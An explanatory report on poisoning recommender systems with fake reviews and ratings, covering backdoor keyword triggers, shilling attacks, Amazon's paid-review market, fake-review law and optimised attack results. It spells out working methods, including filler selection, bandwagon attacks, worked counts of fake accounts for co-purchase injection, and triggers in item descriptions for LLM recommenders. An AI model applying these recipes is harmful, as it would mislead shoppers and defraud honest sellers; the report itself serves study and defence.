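# Fake reviews as a way to poison recommender systems: promoting products and planting keyword triggers

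## What is a recommender, and what does it mean to poison one with reviews?

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will like and ranks them accordingly. Online shops use recommenders to choose which products to show each customer, and video and music services use them to choose what comes up next. The predictions are based on user data such as star ratings, purchases, clicks and written reviews. On many sites, anyone with an account can add to that data, including people with a product to sell. A seller who writes fake reviews may only want to persuade shoppers, but the recommender may also use those reviews to decide which products shoppers see.

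Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone adds or alters training data to make the trained model behave as they want. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives as a prime example a crowd of hired users who post fraudulent ratings for a small fee each. Fake reviews only partly fit the definition, and which part they fit depends on what the software does with a review.

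### Ratings, review text and language models

The main method in the field is collaborative filtering, which uses only ratings or purchases. It is based on the idea that two customers who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Star ratings, for example, can be arranged in a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the recommender estimates the missing ratings.

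One common way of doing this is matrix factorisation. Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Review-based Recommender Systems*, write the prediction as

r̂ = P · Q + b

where r̂ is the predicted rating, P is a short list of numbers for the customer, Q is a list of the same length for the product, and b is a correction term. The dot means: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. Take a customer with P = (1.0, 0.2) and a kettle with Q = (0.9, 0.5). The product of the lists is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, and with b = 3.2 the predicted rating comes to 4.2 stars. Nobody writes these numbers in by hand. Training adjusts them until the predictions lie as close as possible to the ratings that customers really gave. To make a recommendation, the system then predicts a rating for every product the customer has not yet rated and shows the ten with the highest predictions. With purchases instead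 of stars, the cells record whether a customer bought the product, and the rest works in much the same way.

A simpler variant skips the fitting. It finds the customers whose histories are most similar to this customer's and bases its recommendation on what they liked.

Either way, the system's only data about the kettle is its column in the table. One more rating will hardly matter if the column already contains 5,000, but if it contains four, the new rating will make up a fifth of the data.

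Review-based recommenders use the text of reviews, either alongside star ratings or instead of them. Hasan and colleagues explain that ratings are scarce and that a number alone doesn't show why a user chose it. Four stars could mean a good kettle with an ugly handle or a dull kettle at a good price, and the reason is often clear from the review. *Joint Deep Modeling of Users and Items Using Reviews for Recommendation* (Zheng, Noroozi and Yu, 2017) introduced an influential early design. One neural network processes all of a user's reviews, a second processes all the reviews of an item, and a shared layer combines the two into a prediction.

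In the notation above, the text supplies two further lists of numbers, X for the customer and Y for the product. (Hasan and colleagues use X for both.) A system that relies on text alone predicts X · Y + b. A system that uses both sources joins the lists end to end, which amounts to adding the two products:

r̂ = P · Q + X · Y + b

This version is simplified, and real networks often combine the lists in more complex ways. But it shows how a fake review can influence the recommender through its star rating, which affects Q, and its text, which affects Y.

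The newest kind of recommender is built around a large language model (LLM). *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems give the model the user's history and the candidate items, usually as text, and the model generates a recommendation. The paper lists Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus among the industrial deployments of language models in recommendation. It also describes systems in which the language model only turns item descriptions and user feedback into features for a conventional recommender. Designers choose whether to include customer reviews in the input. If a recommender receives only titles and descriptions, a reviewer cannot alter the text it receives.

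### One fake review, three routes

Suppose the seller of a mediocre kettle opens an account, gives the kettle five stars and adds an enthusiastic paragraph.

The review's star rating fills one more cell in the table. With matrix factorisation, it has no effect until the shop next trains its model. Training then moves the kettle's list Q slightly towards values that predict high ratings. This raises the kettle's predicted ratings most for genuine customers whose own numbers resemble the fake account's, which is why an attacker's accounts usually rate other products too.

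If the shop runs a review-based recommender, the fake review's text can also enter the training data. The network trains on pairs of review text and star ratings, including the fake pair, and learns which wordings go with which ratings. This may affect products other than the kettle. If the network learns to give a phrase more weight, that phrase may also count for more on a toaster's page.

The last route needs no training. According to *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), most review-based recommenders also use reviews at inference, when a trained model makes a prediction, to have the latest information. A review of the kettle posted in the morning may therefore change a prediction that afternoon, because it is added to the model's input, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Chiang and colleagues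 illustrate this with a single added review that raises a predicted rating from 4.5 stars to 5. An LLM-based recommender with reviews in its prompt is vulnerable in the same way.

Strictly speaking, only attacks that go through the training data are data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary for such attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning in the training stage, where the adversary controls some of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It classifies changes to the input of a finished model as evasion. For reviews and product text, a plainer name for evasion is "serving-time manipulation", which means changing text that an already trained model reads when it makes a recommendation.

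The literature on recommenders uses "poisoning" more loosely. Chiang and colleagues write of "poisoned reviews" although they define success by what happens when a review joins the model's input, and Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) list that method under data poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*. The distinction matters because the remedy differs. If the shop deletes the review, a serving-time effect ends once the model stops receiving it, but a model trained on the review keeps what it learned until somebody retrains it.

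Nguyen and colleagues make the same distinction, using a shop as their example. An altered product listing or browsing history sways what one user sees in the current session, while fraudulent reviews in the training data bias the model for many users over a long time. The contrast in duration is less clear for reviews, because a review stays on the page and a model that reads the page can use it in every session, for any customer to whom it might show the kettle. The distinction is also less clear for the simple lookup variant of collaborative filtering, which has no separate training step. A fake rating can take effect the next time the system searches for similar customers, and researchers still call that poisoning.

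The same review can work by more than one route, since it can sway a model that is already trained and later become part of the training data for that model's successor.

### Promotion and backdoors

In a promotion attack, the attacker tries to get a chosen product, the target item, recommended to more users. Older papers call this a shilling or push attack. Wang, Yu and colleagues consider it typical of individual vendors, whereas they attribute attempts to ruin a system's recommendations in general more to rival platforms. The target item moves up the lists as soon as the fake data takes effect, and anybody who tracks its position can see the change.

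A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a phrase or some other pattern. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Similarly, a shop's backdoored recommender would rank kettles sensibly until a particular phrase appeared in the text it reads, and then favour one brand because poisoned training examples had tied the phrase to that outcome.

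The delay makes a backdoor hard to notice. An attack that degrades a whole model shows up in routine accuracy checks, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered need not reduce accuracy. The delay also means that the attacker needs more control. In the same taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the data that the finished model later receives. The model has to learn the trigger during training, and the attacker has to supply it again later to activate the backdoor. A recommender trained only on star ratings or purchases therefore cannot have a keyword backdoor, because it receives no keywords.

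Two decades of published experiments have tested using fake accounts to promote products, but none appears to have planted a trigger in a recommender through customer reviews. The promotion experiments therefore don't show that this kind of backdoor would work.

### What a reviewer can touch

Much of what an attack can achieve comes down to who is allowed to edit what. In an ordinary shop the division looks roughly like this:

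| | Outside reviewer | Seller | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, stars, review text, time of posting | Yes | Only by posing as a customer | Yes |
| Product title, description, images | No | Yes, for own products | Yes |
| Training procedure, model parameters, source code | No | No | Yes |

"Insider" here means an employee with access to the system, or an outside supplier of code or ready-made models. The columns can overlap, since a seller who opens fake accounts has the powers of both seller and reviewer.

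The top row matters because, in a recommender that predicts star ratings, the stars are the label, the answer that the model should learn to give, and the reviewer chooses them freely. Many poisoning experiments in other fields assume that the attacker can supply an example but not its label. For example, a malware researcher may upload a file, but antivirus software decides whether to call it malicious. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks clean-label and note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples. The reviewer loses the advantage of choosing the label if the recommender predicts the next purchase, because the label is then a transaction, which a review alone does not produce.

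A reviewer also cannot control whether the shop keeps a review, when it retrains the model, or which reviews it passes to the model. The number of accounts is limited in practice. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a large batch of fake users tends to have markers that distinguish it from genuine users.

The middle row matters most when reading about language models. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe backdoor attacks on LLM-based recommenders that put the trigger in item descriptions, which sellers control and outside reviewers do not. Such a result gives reason to worry about sellers, but applying it to reviewers requires a further argument that the model treats review text in the same way.

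### Four measurements

Experiments on promotion mostly report a hit ratio or a prediction shift. The hit ratio, written HR@10 for a list of ten, is the share of genuine users whose top ten recommendations include the target item. If the kettle is in the top ten for 50 of 10,000 users before an attack and 400 afterwards, HR@10 rises from 0.5% to 4%. With several target items, Wang, Yu and colleagues count every appearance of a target in users' lists and divide by the number of users times the number of targets. A hit ratio measured after an attack means little without the ratio from before it, because a popular product has a high hit ratio even without an attack.

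Prediction shift is the average change the attack causes in an item's predicted rating. If the predictions for three users go from 3.8 to 4.1, from 4.0 to 4.0 and from 3.0 to 3.6, the shift is (0.3 + 0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3 stars.

The size of a change in a product's score doesn't determine how far the product moves in the ranking. If a kettle's score rises from 4.1 to 4.4 but ten rivals score 4.6, it still won't enter anyone's top ten. A rise of only 0.06 can move it from the bottom of a group of fifty rivals to above them all if their scores fall between 4.40 and 4.45. An experiment that reports only the change in score therefore doesn't show that any customer would see a different list.

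The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wants. If the trigger phrase appears in 200 test cases and the model picks the attacker's brand in 170 of them, the ASR is 85%. This rate also has to be compared with how often the model picks that brand without the phrase. If it does so in 80% of those cases, the trigger has added very little.

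The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. It measures the size of the attack rather than its effect. If 500 of the 100,000 reviews in a training set are fake, the rate is 0.5%. Papers on recommenders often count accounts instead. Wang, Yu and colleagues report that studies commonly let the attacker control fake users equal to 1% of the original dataset, which they consider a considerable expense for a real attacker. The two measures can give very different figures for the same attack. In a shop with 100,000 users and two million reviews, 1,000 fake accounts that post one review each add 1% to the accounts but only 0.05% to the reviews.

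## What do fake reviews do for products on real shopping sites?

The best field evidence comes from Amazon. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) recorded what happened to products whose sellers bought five-star reviews. Earlier researchers mostly had to guess which reviews were fake, using odd rating patterns or a site's own filter. He and her colleagues could identify the products directly because they sent assistants into the private Facebook groups where sellers advertised for reviewers. A later version, with revised estimates, is the first chapter of Sherry He's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023).

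### A market in five-star reviews

Between March and October 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had roughly 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day, although many sellers and reviewers probably belonged to several groups at once. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them. In nearly every deal, the reviewer bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. Sellers also offered a commission for about 15% of products, which averaged $6.24.

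A review bought this way is also a purchase. Amazon marks it as a "Verified Purchase", and the shop records the transaction along with the stars and the text. A recommender that predicts the next purchase can therefore learn from the transaction.

The purchase also accounts for most of the cost. He and colleagues work through two products that both sell for $25, the first costing $15 to make and the second $20. The seller refunds the reviewer's $25 but also receives $25 through Amazon, so the price cancels out. What remains for the cheaper product is the $15 of production, about $1.64 in sales tax, $0.73 for PayPal and an Amazon commission of $2 (8% of the price), or $19.37 in all. An ordinary sale of the same product earns $25 − $15 − $2 = $8, so the fake review pays for itself once it brings in 2.4 extra sales. The product that costs $20 to make needs 8.1. In general, the break-even number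 of sales is

Q = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

where λ is the share of the price left after production costs. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment. It favours cheap goods with high markups, and some of those need only about one extra sale per review.

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which draws on the same kind of Facebook groups, found that sellers bought only positive reviews. The same arithmetic may explain why. To plant a bad review on a rival's page, a seller would have to pay the rival's full price, and every other competitor would share the benefit.

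All of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A language model can write a positive review for almost nothing, but that would have saved these sellers very little, because they were paying for the product, the tax and the fees. Machine-written text should matter more on sites where people can post a review without buying anything.

### Which products, and what happened to them

From October 2019 to June 2020, the assistants picked about 1,500 products from the groups, more or less at random. The researchers then tracked each product's reviews, price, sales rank and position in Amazon's search results, and collected reviews for 2,714 competing products for comparison.

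The products were generally established and well rated when their sellers first asked for reviews. They averaged 4.4 stars, slightly more than their competitors, and the median product had 45 reviews. Only 94 of the 1,500 were in their first month on Amazon. Some of the good ratings may have come from earlier campaigns that nobody observed.

The campaigns were short, with a median of six days and a mean of 23. The outcomes were these:

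| | After the campaign began | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | Rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then began to fade after two weeks | Fell below its level before the campaign |
| New reviews per week | Nearly doubled | Fell |
| Units sold per week (partly estimated) | Rose from about 16 to about 20 | Fell |
| Position in keyword search | Improved by about a third | Kept most of the gain for at least two months |
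| Share of one-star reviews | Not the focus of the analysis | Rose by about 70% |

The last row is the main evidence that the products were worse than their ratings. If sellers of good products were using fake reviews to get noticed, genuine customers should have kept praising them. The one-star share rose most for the youngest products. Two months after their campaigns ended, more than 20% of the ratings for products listed for under 60 days were one-star. One-star ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, since some customers may give them to lower an average they think is too high, though that still implies that they felt misled.

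None of this proves that the reviews caused the extra sales. Many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising in the same weeks, and they tended to start a review campaign when sales were already falling.

In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and without the normal delay, which helped to separate these causes. Sellers who were recruiting reviewers at the time paid for reviews but got almost no lasting increase in their number. They make a reasonable control group because they were doing the same thing as the other sellers in the sample, but at an unlucky time. There were 78 such products, against 1,412 whose sellers recruited at other times. Matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews left 48 and 987 products.

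In Sherry He's dissertation, the products that kept their reviews had a sales rank 31% lower than the controls. A lower number is better on Amazon, so a product that would otherwise have ranked 26,000th, close to the sample median, would have ranked about 18,000th. This doesn't mean 31% more sales, because rank records only the order of products. The difference in reviews behind this result was modest, as their total number of reviews grew by about 10% more than the controls'.

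Sellers in the control group had also hired buyers, and Amazon's purge removed reviews but not purchases. The effect of the hired purchases should therefore largely cancel out in the comparison, leaving the effect of the reviews that shoppers could see.

The control group had only 48 products, and the purge took place in mid-March 2020, when the pandemic was also disrupting shopping. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected all products in a given week, but this doesn't account for the pandemic affecting some products differently from others, such as hand sanitiser and luggage. They also repeated the analysis with false purge dates four weeks before and four weeks after the real one. Neither date produced a difference between the groups, which makes it less likely that the method itself created the result.

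### From persuaded shoppers to the recommender

Fake reviews can influence a recommender that doesn't use reviews as input. Suppose a shopper believes fake reviews of a kettle and buys it. The purchase enters the training data, and the recommender starts to show the kettle to similar customers. Some of them buy it too, which adds more purchases to the data.

In the Amazon study, four extra units a week over an average campaign of 23 days come to roughly 13 sales, some of them to the hired reviewers. That is a small but real addition to the data for a product that sells 16 units a week and has been on the site for a few months. Most of the buyers are ordinary customers, so their purchases look normal.

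Deleting the reviews would not undo this. According to the dissertation, Amazon eventually removed about 43% of the reviews posted for the products in the sample, compared with 23% for products whose sellers were not seen recruiting reviewers. But the median time from posting to deletion was 53 days, and the mean was over 100. Most campaigns had ended long before then. Shoppers had already acted on the reviews, and their purchases stayed in the records.

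The effect on later recommendations depends on the data the recommender learns from. Suppose half of those shoppers hate the kettle. If the system is trained on star ratings, their one-star reviews push its predictions for the kettle back down. But a system trained only on purchases counts all those sales in the kettle's favour, unless the shop also records returns or complaints.

Fake reviews may also create a feedback loop, because an inflated predicted rating could lead users with no connection to the seller to rate the product higher. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users who saw manipulated predictions tended to shift their ratings towards them. It is unclear whether the predictions changed users' opinions of the items or only the ratings they gave.

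All this is plausible, but the Amazon study did not measure it. The study measured sales rank and search position, and neither is a personalised recommendation. Amazon's sales rank orders products by recent sales and is the same for every customer. Search position is a product's place in the results for a keyword, and the researchers collected it without looking at any individual shopper's history. A product can also climb in search with no recommender involved. Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021) write in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work* that platforms like Amazon use product ratings in their search ranking. Hired reviewers usually searched for a keyword to find the product, so their clicks and purchases may also have helped it climb.

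None of these field studies measures how much of the extra sales came from the recommender. That would require records of which products the site recommended to which customers before and after a campaign, and only the platform has those. Outsiders see only the combined effect of persuasion, search, advertising and recommendation.

After the fake review campaigns ended, the products kept their better search positions for at least two months, but their sales fell. He and colleagues attribute the fall to worse ratings rather than to lost visibility. If recommendations work in a similar way, a product that is recommended more often may still lose customers once they read genuine buyers' reviews. This might be different on a music or video service, where users can try a recommendation without buying anything.

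In 2004, Lam and Riedl cited several early incidents of manipulation. Sony Pictures had admitted in June 2001 that it promoted films with quotations from critics who did not exist, a deception that involved no software. On eBay, users bought good feedback from one another to improve their reputations. Only the third incident is close to the subject of this report. Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders on at least two occasions. At the time, those recommenders included customers' lists and reviews as well as automated suggestions based on what a person had recently viewed or bought.

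Like Amazon, app stores have a market for fake reviews. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) identified 43 providers of fake app reviews. Some charged for reviews, while others ran exchanges where developers reviewed each other's apps.

### Who loses, and what the platform gains

In the newest work on the Amazon market, *Misinformation and Mistrust* (2025), Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li try to estimate the harm from fake reviews. They built a structural model, a set of equations for how shoppers choose and sellers set prices. They fitted it to data on products whose sellers bought reviews, combined with a survey that paid people for revealing their true beliefs about how common fake reviews are. They could then use the model to simulate Amazon with fewer fake reviews, or none.

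Fake reviews can harm shoppers through misinformation and mistrust. Shoppers are misinformed when they believe the fakes and buy worse products. Mistrust leads them to discount all reviews, including honest ones, and so pass over good products. In simulations, fake reviews made consumers worse off, moved sales from honest to dishonest sellers and eventually harmed the platform too. Most of the loss to consumers came from misinformation. Mistrust also led to bad choices, but sellers had to compete harder on price because ratings counted for less, and the lower prices made up for much of the harm.

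The shift in sales matters most for recommenders, because many of them learn from sales. If fake reviews move purchases from honest sellers to dishonest ones, the data will contain too few purchases of the honest sellers' products and too many of the dishonest sellers'. These results come from simulations, though, and the model describes shoppers and prices rather than a recommender that retrains on the resulting purchases.

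The simulations also suggest that platforms may not try hard to remove fake reviews. According to the UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study, quietly removing fakes is the worst policy for the platform's revenue in the short run. The platform loses the inflated sales, and shoppers trust the ratings no more than before because they don't notice the clean-up. The most profitable policy in the model is to convince the public that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to make that believable.

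This gives some reason for caution about platforms' own figures. Outsiders can count reviews that appear and later vanish, as the Amazon study did, but not those that a platform blocks before anybody sees them, so any total for blocked reviews is self-reported. Figures for effort are self-reported too. Amazon claimed to have spent more than $500 million in 2019 and to have employed over 8,000 people to fight fraud and abuse, a category much wider than reviews. Neither kind of figure shows what share of fake reviews gets through.

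Amazon also appeared not to use some of the penalties it had. In their study, He and colleagues never saw it ban a seller or remove a product for buying reviews, and it didn't lower the products' search positions even when it deleted their reviews. They suggest that buying reviews could stop being profitable if Amazon demoted these products in search.

### What the law prohibits

The United States and the United Kingdom have both recently banned fake reviews explicitly. The rule from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took effect on 21 October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it prohibits fake reviews, reviews by insiders or relatives who do not disclose the connection, and the suppression of negative reviews. It also prohibits incentives that depend on the review's content,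 which covers the Facebook deal that offers a refund for a five-star review.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each fake review as a violation, twenty could cost a seller over $1 million in penalties, while buying them at the $19.37 each worked out above would cost less than $400. The rule also made enforcement quicker because the FTC can now go straight to federal court for civil penalties, as the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) notes.

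So far the FTC has used this power sparingly. Its first public step was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) notes that the letters are not formal findings that anyone broke the rule. A court case against Premium Home Service followed. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule, among other claims, and Minnesota's attorney general filed a separate, similar suit.

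In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has treated fake reviews as automatically unfair and illegal since April 2025. The ban also covers paid reviews that don't make the payment clear. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide cases without going to court and fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. *Fake reviews*, a guide by the law firm Cripps, says companies that publish reviews must also take "reasonable and proportionate steps", with more expected of larger and riskier platforms.

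The CMA began with guidance and a three-month grace period, then sent 54 advisory letters in July 2025. On 27 March 2026 it opened investigations into Autotrader, Just Eat, Feefo, Dignity and Pasta Evangelists, which TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* identifies as the first formal fake-review cases under the Act. BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews* reports that the CMA is asking whether Dignity had its staff write positive reviews of its crematoria, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps. The CMA said in its announcement, *Fake and misleading reviews*, that it had not reached any conclusions. Its first fine under its new powers, £473,000 for Euro Car Parks in February 2026, was for failing to answer a request for information and did not involve reviews.

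Amazon and Google had already given the CMA formal undertakings in 2025, after investigations under the older law. Pressure on platforms may achieve more than pursuing sellers one by one, because penalties from an American court or a British regulator are hard to collect in China, where many of the sellers are based. He et al. matched about 70% of the products in their sample to a seller in US trademark records, and 84% of those sellers were in China.

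## How do fake ratings push a product up a recommendation list?

A fake account that rates only the seller's kettle, giving it five stars, does little to promote it. In a system that looks for similar customers, the account has no ratings in common with anyone, so it doesn't affect anyone's recommendations. Most research on promotion attacks is therefore about which other products each account should rate.

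### The parts of a fake profile

*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) divides a shop's products into four groups by how a fake profile treats them. The target item gets the highest rating. Selected items are products, such as bestsellers, that the attacker picks to steer the attack towards certain customers. Filler items make the profile resemble an ordinary customer's. The profile leaves everything else unrated.

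In *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020), every fake profile has the same selected items but its own fillers. To promote the kettle, for example, all the accounts might rate the shop's most popular toaster, while one also rates a lamp and a frying pan, and another some towels and a bookshelf. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) keeps this structure but lets the accounts write reviews as well. Many papers use "filler" for everything except the target, including the selected items.

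Fillers disguise an account, but they also determine how much its rating of the target counts. The user-based recommender that Lam and Riedl attacked in 2004 is a good example. To predict a customer's rating of a film, it takes the 20 people most similar to her among those who have rated it, and computes

prediction = her average rating + weighted average of (neighbour's rating of the film − neighbour's average rating)

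where more similar neighbours get more weight. The fillers affect this in two ways. They decide whether the fake account is similar enough to the customer to be one of the 20, and they set the account's own average. An account that gives everything five stars has an average of 5, so its rating of the target adds 5 − 5 = 0. If the fillers bring its average down to 3.6, the same five stars add 1.4. With 20 neighbours like that, a customer who averages 3.5 stars gets a prediction of 4.9.

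Under this formula, obscure products are easier to promote because only people who have rated the film can be neighbours. If eight genuine users have rated it, fake accounts can easily take most of the 20 neighbour places, but if 2,000 have, the fakes must be more similar to the customer than nearly all of those users.

Adding fillers doesn't always strengthen the attack. In that experiment, Lam and Riedl had each fake account rate every film in the dataset because the recommender reduced the similarity between two people who had few films in common. Later experiments with other recommenders used 10 to 50 fillers, and adding more helped in some datasets but weakened the attack in others.

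### Random, average and bandwagon attacks

Lam and Riedl tested two ways of rating the fillers. In the random attack, the ratings vary around the site-wide average of 3.6 stars. In the average attack, they vary around each film's own average, which makes the fake accounts more similar to real users. The attacker needs to know those averages, but many sites publish them.

The data covered 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The attack promoted 22 films at once. Before the attack, an average of 0.57 of these films appeared in a user's top 40. After 100 fake accounts used the average attack, about 11.5 did. With the random attack, about 10 did, so knowing each film's average rating helped only a little.

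An item-based recommender was much harder to manipulate. It predicts a customer's rating of a film from her own ratings of similar films, so a fake five-star rating doesn't enter the calculation directly and can only change which films count as similar. The random attack was the strongest. It raised the number of top-40 places held by the target films from 0.24 to about 0.8, even though it raised predicted ratings by only 0.07 stars on average. The average attack raised predicted ratings by 0.47 stars but gained fewer places.

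In a bandwagon attack, the selected items are the shop's most popular products. Many customers have bought or rated these products, so the fake accounts overlap with a large share of customers and are likely to become their nearest neighbours. The attacker needs only a list of bestsellers. These three methods are now mainly baselines for newer attacks, which don't always beat them by much.

### Thirty accounts beside one popular product

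Many shops also show a list of related products on each product's page, under a heading such as "Customers who bought this also bought". These lists are the same for every customer, and a few fake accounts can change them.

Suppose a shop scores each pair of products by the number of buyers they share, divided by the square root of the product of their buyer counts:

score = shared buyers / √(buyers of one × buyers of the other)

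The division stops bestsellers from appearing beside every product just because many people buy them. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attribute this formula to an Amazon publication, with views in place of purchases. The details of Amazon's system are not public.

Popular item P has 1,000 buyers. Its rival Q has 100, of whom 40 also bought P, and the target T has 10, none of whom bought P. Then 30 fake accounts buy both P and T:

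| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of P | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| Buyers of T | 10 | 40 |
| Score of Q beside P | 40 / √(1,000 × 100) = 0.126 | 40 / √(1,030 × 100) = 0.125 |
| Score of T beside P | 0 | 30 / √(1,030 × 40) = 0.148 |

T now ranks above Q on P's page, although Q still has more buyers in common with P. Three-quarters of T's buyers are fake accounts that also bought P, so the association between T and P looks very strong. The attacker could have achieved this with only 23 fake accounts. If T had started with 1,000 genuine buyers who had no interest in P, the attacker would have needed 135.

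The number of fake accounts needed depends on the exact formula. Yang and colleagues report that YouTube divided by the product of the two counts without taking the square root. With that formula, seven accounts would put T above Q. The formula favours obscure items so strongly that YouTube also excluded videos with too few views.

The example leaves out the cost. If the shop counts only purchases, each account must buy P as well as T. The seller gets back most of the money spent on T but pays full price for P, which another company sells. At $20 each, the 30 purchases of P cost $600. The reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook could make this cheaper if they used their own accounts, because their earlier purchases would already serve as fillers. But they would not have chosen those purchases to help the kettle.

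### Choosing the fake data by optimisation

Random and average attacks use the same recipe against every recommender. An attacker who knows how the system works can instead search for the fake profiles that would promote the target most. This is a two-level problem:

choose F to maximise HR(w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(w, D + F)

Here F is the fake data, D the genuine data, w the numbers the model learns, L its training error and HR the target's hit ratio. At the inner level, the shop trains its model as usual on all its data, including the fakes. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the fakes that make the trained model recommend the target to the most people.

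The problem is hard because every change to F produces a different trained model, so checking each candidate exactly requires retraining. There are also far too many candidates to check, since a single account can choose ten fillers from 1,682 films in about 5 × 10²⁵ ways. The hit ratio gives the search little guidance because it doesn't change until the target enters somebody's top ten. Researchers therefore replace it with a smooth measure of how close the target is to entering, and adjust the fake data step by step in the direction that improves this measure.

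Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that treats customers and products as a network. A random walk starts at a customer, moves to a product she has rated, then to another customer who has rated it, and so on. The walk is more likely to follow higher ratings, and at each step it has a 30% chance of returning to the start. The system recommends the products that the walk visits most often. A fake account rates both the target and other products, called fillers. The walk can then go from a customer to a filler she has rated, to the fake account, and on to the target. The best fillers are products that many customers' walks pass through.

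One method adds fake accounts one at a time. For each account, it treats the ratings as adjustable weights, optimises them, and keeps the ten products with the largest weights as fillers. It then discards the weights and draws each filler's star rating from a distribution based on that product's genuine ratings, much as in the average attack.

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the approach to a neural network. Retraining such a network from scratch for every small change to the fake ratings would take too long, so they trained a copy, which they call the poison model. They first trained it normally, then continued with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded ranking the target highly. They used the copy's predictions for each fake user to choose 30 filler products for that user to rate. Each time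 the method chose a product as a filler, it became less likely to choose that product again, so the fake accounts' ratings covered more of the catalogue.

Both studies tested target items that had very few ratings. The simple attacks in the table are the random, average and bandwagon attacks, wherever the researchers tested them:

| Study and dataset | Fake accounts | HR@10 before | Best simple attack | Optimised attack | Genuine users reached |
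|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Amazon Instant Video (5,073 users) | 1% (about 51) | 0.01% | 3.23% | 5.76% | About 292 |
| Fang and colleagues, MovieLens-100K (943 users) | 1% (about 9) | 0% | 0% | 0.42% | About 4 |
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-100K (943 users) | 5% (about 47) | 0% | 0.25% | 2.06% | About 19 |
| Huang and colleagues, Last.fm (701 users) | 5% (about 35) | 0.03% | 1.18% | 1.61% | About 11 |
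| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-1M (6,040 users) | 5% (about 302) | 0% | 0.34% | 0.60% | About 36 |

The first row is the source of the 2018 paper's best-known claim, that 1% fake users can get an item recommended to 580 times more people. The figure is correct, but it is so large mainly because the target had almost no recommendations before the attack. The average attack alone would have multiplied the target's hit ratio by more than 300, so the optimisation less than doubled the result. The optimisation made more difference on MovieLens-100K, where the simple attacks failed completely, but the optimised attack reached only about four people there.

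The numbers of users reached, in the last column, are less impressive than the multiples. On Last.fm, a music site, about 35 fake accounts got the target recommended to 11 genuine users. On MovieLens-1M, about 302 fake accounts got it recommended to 36. An attacker with that many accounts might do better to post fake reviews that persuade shoppers directly.

### When the attacker does not know the system

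The results above assume that the attacker knows the recommendation method and has the ratings it learns from. An outsider usually has to guess the method. The standard solution is to train a substitute model on public data, design fake profiles that work against it, and hope that they also work against the real one.

Fang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker guesses the wrong recommender algorithm. They used fake profiles optimised for their graph-based recommender against matrix factorisation, with target items chosen at random. The profiles still promoted the targets, but practically no better than a random attack did. On the Amazon data, with 1% fake accounts, the target entered the top ten of 41.6% of users under the optimised attack and 41.4% under the random one. On MovieLens-100K, the optimised attack raised the hit ratio from 1.04% to 1.24%, and the random attack raised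 it to 1.25%.

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker with a smaller gap in knowledge, who knew that the target was a neural network of a certain type and had its training data, but didn't know how many layers it had. With 5% fake accounts on Last.fm, the optimised attack still raised the hit ratio of unpopular items from 0.01% to 1.84%, compared with 1.01% for the best alternative. Missing data also weakened the attack only slightly. On MovieLens-1M, an attacker who saw only 30% of the ratings got a random target item to a hit ratio of 0.92%, compared with 0.99% for one who saw them all.

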